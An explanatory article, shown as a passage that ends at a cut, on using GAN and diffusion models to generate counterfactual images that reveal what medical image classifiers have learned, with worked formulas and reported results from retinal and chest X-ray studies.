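# Generative counterfactual images for showing experts what a classifier has learned

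## The image pair and what it is meant to show

A counterfactual image is a real image edited as little as possible to change a classifier's answer while still looking real. The original and the edited version form a pair, and any difference between them is a candidate for what the classifier responds to. Researchers produce these pairs with generative models, which are programs that learn to make new images resembling those in a dataset. They have tried this on retinal photographs, chest X-rays, brain scans, and everyday pictures of faces and animals. In medicine, the aim is for specialists to work out from the pairs what a classifier learned from its training data, including signs that no specialist knew to look for.

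A well-known case involves fundus photographs, which are colour photographs of the back of the eye. They show the retina, the blood vessels that run across it and the optic disc, the pale round area where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Ophthalmologists read these photographs for diseases such as diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the small vessels of the retina, but they are not trained to tell a man's retina from a woman's. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors in Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained neural networks on data from 284,335 patients and predicted sex with an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.97. Here the AUC is the probability that the network gives a random man's photograph a higher "male" score than a random woman's, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

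Later networks can also predict sex from retinal photographs, but most have scored lower, and how well they do depends heavily on the data. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) lists an AUC of 0.93 for *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021), which used about 174,000 training images, compared with the Google group's 1.8 million or so. It lists AUCs of 0.60 to 0.75 for networks trained on only 1,700 to 3,300 images. Dataset size doesn't explain all of the difference. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reached only 0.80 with 135,667 photographs from a mixed clinical population, but 0.90 with volumes from optical coherence tomography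 (OCT), a scan that shows the retina in cross-section. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) reports 0.93 from single photographs and 0.95 with a person's two eyes averaged.

People do not see the difference between men's and women's fundus photographs unaided. In each of 100 trials, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, showed 26 ophthalmologists a man's and a woman's photograph side by side and asked which was the man's. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6 per cent of the time, statistically no better than chance, and 31 people with no experience of such images scored 52.0 per cent.

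### Why a heatmap is not enough

The usual tool for examining a classifier is the saliency map, a heatmap of the parts of an image to which the classifier's answer is sensitive. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017), the preprint of the Google study, includes such maps for predictions of sex. Three ophthalmologists, who did not know what the maps were supposed to explain, ticked the anatomy highlighted in each of 100 maps. They agreed that the optic disc was highlighted in 78 per cent of the maps, vessels in 71 per cent and nonspecific features in 50 per cent. The maps came from smaller, weaker networks that the group had trained only to produce them, so the highlighted locations are for a different model from the one that scored 0.97.

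A heat map can show an ophthalmologist that the optic disc matters to a classifier, but not what about the disc matters. The disc could be larger in one sex, or paler, or sharper at the edge, and the map would look the same in each case. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, distinguish the "where" of a feature from the "what", meaning its texture, shape or size. The maps in the 2025 study by Delavari and colleagues have the same limit. Their networks classified sex in patients who had diabetic retinopathy, and the maps highlighted the macula (the centre of the retina) in women and the disc and outer vessels in men. The group hypothesises that women may be more prone to swelling of the macula, but acknowledges that the maps cannot show which lesions, if any, the networks used.

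Another weakness of heatmaps is that they explain an answer without comparing it to any alternative. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that identifies a seabird as a crested auklet. A heatmap may mark the crown, the slender neck and the coloured beak. Much of this doesn't explain why the answer was not "red-faced cormorant", because the two species share many of the marked parts and differ in the beak.

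### Classifiers and generators

A classifier is a model that takes an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "healthy" and "diabetic retinopathy". It computes these probabilities from the pixel values through a long series of arithmetic operations, using adjustable numbers called parameters. The main network of Poplin and colleagues had 22 million. Training starts from random parameters. A program feeds in an image with a known label, compares the prediction with the label, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across the dataset. Because nobody specifies which features the network should use, people have to study the trained network to find out which ones it does use.

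The last layer of the network yields one raw score per class, the *logit*, which can be any number. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. The *gradient* of a class probability with respect to the image has one entry for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which the probability changes as that value increases slightly. Many saliency methods draw gradients as a heatmap. Counterfactual methods can instead use them as directions in which to change the image.

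A generator is a model trained to produce images like those in a dataset, and here it edits a given image. Many generators build each image from a list of numbers, its coordinates in a *latent space*, and changing these coordinates changes the image. In a well-organised latent space, a step in one direction might widen the retinal veins and leave everything else unchanged. A visual property that can be increased or decreased on its own is called an attribute. Editing a real photograph with such a generator requires the photograph's coordinates, which another network, the encoder, can estimate.

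The main families differ in how they learn to make images:

- A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains the generator against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images in small steps, and makes a new image by starting from noise.
- An invertible network maps an image to latent coordinates and exactly back again, so it needs no separate encoder.

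*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes how the first visual counterfactuals relied on gradients alone or on a restricted set of manipulations, and how researchers then adopted generative models to keep the results looking like real images. In one of the newest methods, *CounterFlow* (2026), Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues use flow matching, which learns a field of directions for moving an image towards the target class. They report that it needs less computation than GAN or diffusion methods.

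### The definition

Let $x$ be the original image, $f$ the classifier, $k$ the target class (some class other than the one the classifier now reports), and $f_k(x)$ the probability that the classifier gives to $k$. A counterfactual image $x'$ solves

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_k(x') \geq \tau \quad \text{and} \quad x' \in \mathcal{M}$$

where $d$ measures how far apart two images are, $\tau$ is a confidence threshold such as 0.9, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of realistic images. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the search in nearly this form. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, call the three conditions closeness, validity and realism, and Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an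 AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, carry them over to the eye: the change should be minimal and realistic, and the classifier should be confident in its new answer.

Nobody can write down the set of realistic images, so researchers use a generator in its place. Programs also tend to replace the strict requirement that the classifier output the target class with a penalty for missing it. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the common form, a loss that adds this penalty to one for distance from the original image. The researcher chooses how much weight each penalty gets.

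The distance and the threshold also affect the edit. Augustin and colleagues chose a $d$ that adds up the absolute differences between pixels because it tends to keep the edit in a few places. The threshold determines how bold the edit is. Bender and colleagues prefer an edit that changes few meaningful features to the numerically smallest one. They consider a face on the border between "smiling" and "serious". The smallest edit that changes the classifier's answer may be a faint scatter of unrelated pixels, whereas a plain change to the mouth is larger, but a person can understand it.

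The formula has no term for disease. Whether $x'$ belongs to the target class depends only on the classifier's output. This dependence distinguishes a counterfactual image from several similar things.

### Adversarial examples, unpaired images and causal counterfactuals

Without the condition of realism, the formula describes an adversarial example, an image changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the classifier err. Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, observed that an adversarial perturbation is essentially "a counterfactual by a different name". They warned that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for natural images until researchers better understood the structure of such data. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, treat the two as the same optimisation problem and ask why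 only one of them explains anything. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) summarises their answer as a difference in the meaning of what changes, not in the mathematics. An ophthalmologist can see and discuss a wider vein, but not a pattern of imperceptible noise.

In practice, methods meant to produce counterfactual images can produce adversarial examples instead. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) tested a diffusion method on several classifiers and found that this happened with most of them: the classifier's answer changed, but the image did not come to show the target class. The exception was the only robust classifier, meaning one trained to resist adversarial examples. For that classifier, around 70 per cent of the edited images passed a check that they had really moved to the target class. The gradients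 of robust classifiers tend to point at visible features, while those of ordinary classifiers are noisier. Using a generator reduces the problem but does not remove it. Bender and colleagues argue that a perfectly realistic edit can still exploit a local quirk of the classifier that is a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

A counterfactual pair shows the expert the same eye in both images. Two real photographs, one from each class, would contain nothing invented by a generator, but two people's retinas differ in the path of every vessel, and their photographs may also differ in lighting and camera, so the expert cannot tell which differences matter. Goyal and colleagues partly achieve this using only real images. Their method takes a second photograph that the classifier assigns to the other class and looks for the fewest regions that would change the classifier's answer if copied into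 the first. The number of regions must be limited because the program could otherwise replace the whole picture.

A causal counterfactual concerns the patient. Ilanchezian and colleagues open with such a question, asking how the fundus image would have looked if the subject had had diabetic retinopathy. A full answer would need a model of what the disease does to this particular retina and of what else would change along with it. Their method instead computes the change to the image that makes a classifier predict diabetic retinopathy, which matches the causal answer only to the extent that the classifier relies on the effects of the disease. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) makes the distinction explicit by contrasting the explanation of a vision system with its own causal framework for editing images.

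One of the classifiers that Lang and colleagues examined predicts low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, from photographs of the outer eye. They found that its predictions were correlated with eye makeup. Makeup here is a confounder, a feature that is correlated with the label in the dataset but is not a sign of the condition. An edit that changes the makeup may accurately show what the classifier has learned, but it does not show what anaemia does to a face. The group states that its method does not establish causes.

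### What has to hold for the pair to teach

Machine teaching, in the sense used here, is the use of a trained model to help people learn a task that the model performs better than they do. For a counterfactual pair to teach an expert what the classifier learned, six things must be true:

1. The edit changes the classifier's answer.
2. It changes only features that the classifier uses.
3. The expert sees the change.
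4. The expert names it correctly.
5. The named feature has the same effect in real images.
6. The expert can use the feature on new images.

The list omits two properties that studies often measure. *Realism* means people cannot tell the edited image from a real one. *Clinical meaningfulness* means the edit adds or removes features that clinicians recognise as signs of the condition. Both are useful, but neither guarantees any of the six premises. A generator trained on many diseased eyes could add convincing haemorrhages while the classifier responded to a slight colour change that came with them. Conversely, an edit to eye makeup can meet all six premises and have no clinical meaning.

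Running the classifier once on the edited image shows whether its answer changes. It is far harder to check that nothing irrelevant changed, because there is seldom an independent record of which features a real classifier uses. An *artifact* is a visible change that comes from the generator or its training rather than from what the classifier uses, and an expert cannot recognise one by eye. Bender and colleagues therefore conclude that a poor-looking edit that correctly exposes the classifier's features is more useful than a good-looking one that does not.

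*Faithfulness* means that an edit shows all the features the classifier uses and no others. This is a stronger requirement than the second premise, and one image pair seldom meets it. In an example from the same paper, a classifier stops predicting "blond" if the person's hair is darkened, but also if a beard is added. Someone who saw only the darkened hair would correctly learn that the classifier uses hair color, but would miss that it also wrongly uses beards. Bender and colleagues therefore want several different counterfactuals for each image.

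The change between the images should be small but visible, and the smallest edits are the easiest to overlook. Experts may also misname the change they see. If a vein becomes both wider and darker, an ophthalmologist may report the width when the classifier responds to the darkness. Delavari and colleagues note that people interpret a network's visualisations subjectively, and that this problem is worst for tasks human experts cannot do themselves, where there would be most to learn. Lang and colleagues therefore treat the names their specialists give as hypotheses for later study. They also restrict their method to classifiers with an AUC above roughly 0.8, reasoning that a weak classifier has little worth visualising.

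The 2023 study by Delavari and colleagues gives some evidence of how often a plausible name fails on real photographs. They drew 14 hypotheses about sex differences from heatmaps and from images optimised so that their network would score them as more male or more female. Nine held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those nine held up again on a further 400. The rate may not carry over to better tools, because their visualisations were not counterfactual images in the sense defined above and their network performed modestly, with an AUC of 0.73 at best. Some of the hypotheses that failed may also describe real differences too small to detect in samples of this size. Even a well-supported difference between men's and women's eyes does not show that the network relied on it.

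A difference can be reliable across hundreds of eyes but still too slight, or too variable from person to person, for anyone to judge from a single photograph. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether experts can use a feature, on images the experts have not studied. In the same study, the ophthalmologists improved after a short training session on the features that had not been ruled out.

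## Editing an image until the classifier changes its answer

In *Explaining the black-box smoothly*, Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2023) show the steps between the two sides of a classifier's decision, which an image pair leaves out. Their program edits one chest X-ray into a series of images for which the classifier's probability of a disease climbs from near 0 to near 1, and a radiologist can watch the series as a short video. In the series for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), the heart tends to take up more of the chest as the probability rises.

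### Progressive exaggeration

The method extends an earlier one from the same group called progressive exaggeration. It takes an X-ray $x$ and a desired probability $c$, which the group describes as a knob. An encoder $E$ turns the X-ray into latent coordinates, and the generator $G$ of a GAN builds an edited image from them with the knob at $c$:

$$x_c = G(E(x), c)$$

The group divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins, so the knob has ten positions. Training adjusts $E$, $G$ and a discriminator $D$, the network that tries to tell generated X-rays from real ones, while the classifier $f$ stays as it is. The objective adds up three losses, each with its own weight:

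$$\min_{E,G}\;\max_{D}\;\; \lambda_{\text{GAN}} L_{\text{GAN}} + \lambda_f L_f + \lambda_{\text{rec}} L_{\text{rec}}$$

$L_{\text{GAN}}$ keeps the generated X-rays realistic. As the discriminator gets better at spotting them, the generator has to produce more realistic ones. Without this loss, the generator could get the desired classifier output with blurred or impossible anatomy.

$L_f$ ties the edit to the classifier's output. Its central part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the classifier gives the edited image a probability $p$ for a disease that is either present or absent, the penalty is

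$$p \ln\frac{p}{c} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-c}$$

With a target score of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.01 for an edit that the classifier scores at 0.85 and about 0.51 for one that it scores at 0.5. $L_f$ also uses the discriminator to enforce the order of the bins. An image meant for the seventh bin has to look as if it belongs above each of the first six. This encourages a gradual series instead of ten unrelated pictures.

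$L_{\text{rec}}$ preserves the patient's identity in the edited image. A GAN with an encoder can drop small or unusual details, such as a pacemaker in a chest X-ray, so the program has to reconstruct the original in two ways. With the knob at the classifier's original probability, it should return the X-ray unchanged. Given its own edited image, with the knob set back to the original probability, it should recover the original X-ray. The loss averages pixel errors separately within each anatomical region, so that a small region counts as much as a large one. The group trained another network to outline the heart and lungs for this step. A further term compares how confidently an object detector finds devices in the original and in the reconstruction.

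None of the three losses compares the edited image directly with the original. By definition, a counterfactual image should be as close as possible to the original, but here $L_{\text{rec}}$ encourages closeness only indirectly, by penalizing changes that the program can't undo. A generator could fade the ribs in the edited image and restore them when converting it back, without increasing $L_{\text{rec}}$.

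Singla and colleagues tested the method on a classifier with AUCs of 0.87 for cardiomegaly, 0.95 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.91 for edema (fluid in the lungs). They took X-rays that the classifier scored below 0.2 or above 0.8, edited them toward the opposite end of the scale, and counted a success when the probability moved by more than 0.8. The success rates were 91, 97 and 98 per cent, respectively. A CycleGAN, which translates between normal and abnormal X-rays without using the classifier, had success rates of 43, 49 and 57 per cent. Its images were statistically closer to real X-rays, but some were identical to the originals and so would look real anyway.

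The edits preserved devices less reliably. Among X-rays in which the detector found a pacemaker, it still found one after editing in 52 per cent, compared with 40 per cent when the group used an ordinary pixel loss. For other hardware, the figures were 63 and 32 per cent. The detector was 80 per cent accurate, so it may have missed some devices that were still there. But a radiologist who sees a pacemaker vanish cannot tell whether the classifier treats pacemakers as a sign of heart disease or the generator failed to preserve it.

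The group also tested whether the edited regions matter to the classifier. They ranked the pixels of each X-ray by how much they differed between the first and last images in its series, then removed them in that order and filled the gaps from the surroundings. The classifier's probability fell faster than when they ranked the pixels with gradient-based saliency maps. This is evidence that the edits are in the right places, but the result would be the same if the generator had drawn the wrong texture there.

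The generator learns from the classifier's outputs, so each new classifier needs a new generator. The group trained a separate one for each of the three diseases. *DISSECT* (2021) notes that progressive exaggeration also finds only one pathway for switching the classifier's answer. If a classifier responds both to the size of the heart and to something else, the series may show one of them or a fixed mixture. *DISSECT* includes a modified version of the method that learns several pathways by giving the generator a second input, the number of the pathway to follow.

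### Noising and denoising a photograph

Diffusion methods separate the generator from the classifier. Researchers train the diffusion model once, without labels, and can then attach different classifiers to it. Augustin and colleagues, in Tübingen, developed this method on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in a thousand classes, and Ilanchezian and colleagues adapted it to retinal images. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models*, a preprint by Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2023), gives the formulas for the retinal system.

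The forward process adds random noise to a photograph $x_0$ over $T$ steps, 1,000 in the retinal system. There is a shortcut to any step $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is noise drawn from a standard normal distribution, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at step $T$, when almost nothing of the photograph remains. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.25, each pixel keeps half its original value, and the noise is multiplied by about 0.87.

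The reverse process goes back one step at a time. A neural network looks at the noisy image and estimates the noise in it, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$. From this estimate the program calculates a mean $\mu_\theta$ for the slightly cleaner image one step earlier. The network also supplies a variance $\Sigma_\theta$, and the program draws the next image at random:

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,t),\; \Sigma_\theta(x_t,t)\big)$$

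If it starts from pure noise and repeats this down to step 0, the result is a new retina that belongs to nobody.

Ilanchezian and colleagues trained their diffusion model on 46,921 fundus photographs from a screening programme and 2,631 from two other datasets with more disease. Since most screened eyes are healthy, they repeated the images of diseased eyes until both groups appeared equally often in training. They did not give the model any labels. Augustin and colleagues explain that if a diffusion model has no information about classes, the features of the target class have to come from the classifier under study. A diffusion model trained with labels could add disease features that it had learned itself.

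### Steering the reverse process

The classifier comes in at each reverse step. The program calculates $g_c$, the gradient of the target class's log probability with respect to the noisy image $x_t$. It multiplies $g_c$ by the variance and adds the result to the mean:

$$\mu_t = \mu_\theta + \Sigma_\theta\, g_c$$

A classifier trained on clean photographs would do badly on a noisy $x_t$, so it receives an estimate of the clean image instead. Solving the forward equation for $x_0$, with the network's estimate in place of the true noise, gives

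$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

This is enough to produce an image of the target class, but it could be anyone's eye. To keep the patient's own vessels and optic disc, the program also penalises the distance $d(x_0, \hat x_0)$ from the original. With $g_d$ for the gradient of this distance, the full shift is

$$\mu_t = \mu_\theta + \Sigma_\theta\,\lVert\mu_\theta\rVert_2\left(\lambda_c\frac{g_c}{\lVert g_c\rVert_2} - \lambda_d\frac{g_d}{\lVert g_d\rVert_2}\right)$$

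The diffusion model pulls each step towards realistic retinas, the classifier towards the target class and the distance term towards the original photograph.

Augustin and colleagues could use the same two weights for every image and classifier because they divided each gradient by its length. Without this rescaling, the gradients may be large for one photograph and tiny for another, and a fixed pair of weights would then give very different edits. They compared their scheme with Blended Diffusion, an image-editing method that does not rescale gradients, and found no setting of Blended Diffusion that worked across images.

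As a second safeguard, the program adds noise to the original photograph only up to step $T/2$ and begins the reverse process there. Augustin and colleagues compared starting points at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the full noise, and chose a half as the best compromise between staying close to the original, looking realistic and showing features of the target class.

The process draws random noise, so repeated runs on one photograph give different edits, though the differences are subtle in the examples that Augustin and colleagues show. This variation helps somewhat in producing several counterfactuals per image, as Bender and colleagues recommend, but different noise will not necessarily reveal a different feature that the classifier uses. The retinal system needs a little over a minute per image on a data-centre graphics card.

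Shifting the mean only approximates the correct distribution, and the approximation relies on the steering term having low curvature. Augustin and colleagues say this condition is hard to verify when the formula includes both a classifier and a distance penalty. Ilanchezian and colleagues acknowledge that an edit is not guaranteed to come from the real distribution of the target class.

### Why an ordinary classifier hardly changes the picture

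When Augustin and colleagues steered the process with an ordinary classifier, the image changed very little. In one example, they tried to turn a ladybird into a weevil. The classifier's probability for "weevil" reached 0.99, but the insect did not change meaningfully. Feeding the classifier the denoised estimate did not prevent this.

A fundus photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values, and an ordinary classifier may respond slightly to nearly all of them. Changing each value by an invisible amount can therefore change the score a lot. The gradient then looks like noise, and following it changes the classifier's answer before a person would notice any difference in the image. The distance penalty makes this worse because it favours the smallest change that reaches the target class, which here produces an adversarial example.

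Adversarial training closes off that route. Ilanchezian and colleagues used an algorithm called TRADES, which minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[-\log p(y_i\mid x_i) + \gamma \max_{\lVert x-x_i\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x_i)\big)\right]$$

over the training images $x_i$ and their labels $y_i$. The first term is the usual reward for a correct answer. For the second, the program searches within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of each training image for the version that disturbs the classifier's probabilities most, and penalises the disturbance. The weight $\gamma$ was 6. A classifier trained like this can no longer depend on scattered, invisible differences. To raise its score, an edit has to change something more substantial, and the gradient tends to point towards structures that people can see, such as haemorrhages.

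In the retinal system, the ordinary and robust classifiers differed most clearly when healthy eyes were edited to show diabetic retinopathy. With the ordinary classifier, which the group calls plain, the added lesions were hardly noticeable. With the robust one, the edits contained clear spots resembling small haemorrhages and microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the vessels. When diseased eyes were edited to look healthy, the choice of classifier made little difference, and both removed lesions well. The diffusion model itself may therefore be responsible for part of the removal, so a vanished lesion is weaker evidence about the classifier than a new one.

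The robust classifier was less accurate than the plain one. On the task of separating eyes with at least moderate retinopathy from the rest, the plain classifier was right for 92.39 per cent of photographs and the robust one for 90.03 per cent. These figures understate the loss because about 90 per cent of the test photographs belonged to the healthier group, so a program that always answered "healthy" would have scored almost as well. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups, fell from 80.67 to 74.35 per cent. Together with the group sizes, these results imply that the plain classifier recognised about two thirds of the photographs of diseased eyes and the robust one only a little over half. For OCT scans the loss was smaller, with balanced accuracy falling from 95.87 to 93.29 per cent.

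A clinic would want to use the plain classifier, and an expert would want to understand it, but its gradients produce no usable picture. The robust classifier produces good pictures, but they show what a less accurate model has learned.

### Cone projection

Augustin and colleagues proposed a compromise that adjusts the robust classifier's gradient to lie within a fixed angle of the plain classifier's gradient. The permitted directions form a cone around the plain gradient, which gives the method its name.

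Let $v$ be the plain gradient, $w$ the robust one and $\alpha$ the angle of the cone. If $w$ already lies inside the cone, it stays as it is. Otherwise the program replaces it with

$$P(w) = \langle u, w\rangle\,u, \qquad u = \sin(\alpha)\,\frac{w_\perp}{\lVert w_\perp\rVert_2} + \cos(\alpha)\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert_2}$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ at right angles to $v$, and $\langle u,w\rangle$ is the dot product. The vector $u$ has length 1 and lies on the edge of the cone, on the side nearest to $w$.

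An example with two pixel values shows the steps. Let the plain gradient be $v = (1, 0)$. Let the robust gradient $w$ have length 1 and point 60 degrees away from $v$, so $w = (0.50, 0.87)$. The cone has an angle of 30 degrees.

1. The part of $w$ at right angles to $v$ is $(0, 0.87)$. Scaled to length 1, it is $(0, 1)$.
2. The sine of 30 degrees is 0.5 and the cosine is 0.87, so $u = 0.5 \times (0,1) + 0.87 \times (1,0) = (0.87, 0.50)$.
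3. The dot product of $u$ and $w$ is $0.87 \times 0.50 + 0.50 \times 0.87 = 0.87$.
4. The projected gradient is $0.87 \times (0.87, 0.50) = (0.75, 0.43)$.

The steering formula then divides by the length, which turns $(0.75, 0.43)$ back into $(0.87, 0.50)$ and keeps only the direction, 30 degrees away from the plain gradient. A small step in this direction still raises the plain classifier's score, at 87 per cent of the greatest possible rate. Augustin and colleagues state that such a step raises the score for any cone narrower than 90 degrees. However, with the formula as printed, if the two gradients are more than 120 degrees apart, the dot product $\langle u,w\rangle$ becomes negative and the result points away from the cone. This should rarely happen with two classifiers trained on the same task.

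The angle determines how much influence the robust classifier has. At 30 degrees, each step has a sideways component half as long as the step itself, in a direction set by the robust classifier. At 15 degrees, it is about a quarter as long. Augustin and colleagues tested angles from 1 to 50 degrees. Angles up to 15 degrees often produced no features of the target class, while at 30 degrees and above every image showed them. They kept 30 because a wider cone would move further from the classifier they wanted to explain. Ilanchezian and colleagues saw the same pattern in healthy eyes, where no lesions appeared at 15 degrees or less.

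When an image is edited to look diseased, the visible changes depend on guidance from a second classifier. In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, that guidance supplied meaningful directions for the edit even when the classifier under study was an untrained, random network.

### How far the edit may go

The weight $\lambda_d$ on the distance term controls how close the edited image stays to the original photograph. Ilanchezian and colleagues varied it on 73 healthy or mildly affected eyes, which they edited towards disease, and 100 diseased eyes, which they edited towards health. An edit failed if the classifier's answer stayed the same.

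| Weight $\lambda_d$ | Failures towards disease (of 73) | Failures towards health (of 100) | What the edits looked like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 | 27 | A few small new lesions, some of them indistinct; traces of severe disease remained |
| 0.5 | 1 | 14 | Much as at 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 6 | More and sharper new lesions; the old ones that remained were fainter |
| 0.2 | Not reported | Not reported | Large, bright new lesions; old ones gone in most eyes; vessels visibly altered |

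Adding disease is easier than removing it, since one or two small spots can be enough to change the classifier's answer, whereas a badly damaged retina has to be repaired all over. In a few eyes with the most advanced stage, lesions remained even at 0.2. Above 0.7 the method stopped being useful in both directions, because new lesions were too faint to notice and old ones were still in place.

The group chose a weight of 0.5 and describes the choice between 0.3 and 0.5 as a matter of judgement. Five new haemorrhages in an edit do not mean that it takes five to change the classifier's answer, because a different weight would have produced two. A "healthy" edit may also keep a few small lesions, because the classifier's healthy group includes mild retinopathy.

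Vessels are harder to interpret. In some healthy edits they were straighter and less spotty, and the group suggests that the method may have captured real effects of diabetes on the vessels. But at the lowest weight the program also redrew vessels heavily because little constrained them. A change that appears at a weight of 0.5 is better evidence about the classifier than one that appears only at 0.2.

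The group also trained a classifier to distinguish five grades of retinopathy, but no setting helped with the two grades that had few training photographs. Edits towards the healthy, mild and moderate grades raised the probability of the intended grade to 0.85 or more, adding tiny dots for mild disease and larger lesions for moderate. Edits towards the severe and proliferative grades usually contained only a couple of scattered haemorrhages, and the probability of the intended grade was below 0.25, so these images fail as counterfactuals. The screening data had only 238 severe and 242 proliferative photographs for training, about 1 per cent of the total. The group says this scarcity is probably the cause, but that its settings may also suit small changes better than large ones.

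### Sparse counterfactuals

Before the diffusion method, members of the same group had tried to do without a generator altogether. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, edit the pixels directly. Their method looks for the image with the highest probability of the target class within a fixed distance $\varepsilon$ of the original:

$$\max_{x}\; \log p_\psi(k\mid x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x - x_0\rVert_p \le \varepsilon$$

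This is the formula for a targeted adversarial attack. For the result to be visible, the classifier $p_\psi$ has to be robust, or at least a combination of a plain classifier and a robust one. A low exponent $p$ in the distance favours large changes to fewer pixels, while a high one favours small changes to many. The group used $p = 1.5$ for everyday photographs and $p = 4$ for retinal images, where 4 had given the most realistic results.

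Even so, the retinal edits had obvious faults. To make a diseased eye look healthy, the program covered the lesions with lines resembling blood vessels instead of filling them in with the background colour, as a realistic edit would. When it added disease, it drew waves around the lesions. The formula doesn't rule out such marks because it rewards only a high score and a short distance. Ophthalmologists spotted these edits easily, but were close to chance at spotting those made with diffusion.

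Augustin and colleagues compared the approaches on everyday photographs, using one robust classifier throughout. Sparse edits stayed closer to the original, with less than half the total pixel change of the diffusion edits, and the classifier was about equally confident in both. The diffusion edits had the better score for realism. The group also asked 20 researchers in machine learning and related fields to judge the images:

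| Share of edits judged to be | Diffusion counterfactuals | Sparse counterfactuals | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful for the target class | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| Realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| Subtle but understandable | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

Blended Diffusion scored highest on realism partly because it sometimes did not change the image. When it was supposed to turn a siamang, a kind of gibbon, into a gorilla, it left the photograph as it was, and 80 per cent of the judges found the result realistic.

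Sparse edits are still a useful check because they are made without a generator. With the target "white shark", the sparse method added the bars of a diving cage. With the target "tench", a freshwater fish, it added human hands and faces. ImageNet photographs of sharks often show a cage, and those of tench often show an angler holding the fish. Augustin and colleagues got similar features from the same classifier with the diffusion method. When two such different methods both add a cage, it very probably comes from the classifier rather than from a generator.

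The diffusion method also revealed previously unknown faults. Edits towards "bee" added flowers but no bee. Edits towards "tiger cat" added a tiger's face, and the group found that the training images for that class included tigers, which have their own class. These features appeared to differing degrees in the robust classifier and in two ordinary ones.

### Changing the recipe

The most inconvenient part of the diffusion method is the robust classifier, which is difficult to train. Augustin and colleagues suggest looking for another way to clean up an ordinary classifier's gradient. DiG-IN, published by Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein in 2024, produces counterfactuals without a robust classifier, but nobody had investigated it on medical images when Ilanchezian and colleagues wrote in 2025. CounterFlow aims to produce counterfactuals faster by using flow matching.

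Other researchers use text to guide the edit. BioMedJourney, which Ilanchezian and colleagues describe as parallel work, learns from pairs of chest X-rays taken of the same patient at different times and a summary of the medical reports. Given an X-ray and a description of what happened next, it generates the later X-ray. This comes closer to answering the causal question of how a disease would have changed the patient. But the reports guide the edit instead of a classifier's gradient, so the images reveal little about what any particular classifier has learned. The method also needs detailed reports and repeated images, and many datasets have neither.

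Ilanchezian and colleagues also suggest steering with a classifier that predicts several things at once, such as age and disease. The program could then make an eye look older while holding the disease constant. Their present system cannot do this. A single edit towards retinopathy may add haemorrhages, brighten deposits and alter small vessels together, and the original and edited images alone do not show how much each change contributed to the classifier's new answer.

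## Editing one attribute at a time

An expert who looks at an edit with several changes may not notice all of them. If an edit towards retinopathy adds five haemorrhages and widens the veins slightly, an ophthalmologist will name the haemorrhages, which are a textbook sign, and has little reason to keep looking. Lang and colleagues point out this weakness in earlier generative methods, where the most striking or familiar change can distract from the rest. The weakness matters most when researchers hope to discover new signs, because a sign that nobody has described is unlikely to be striking or familiar.

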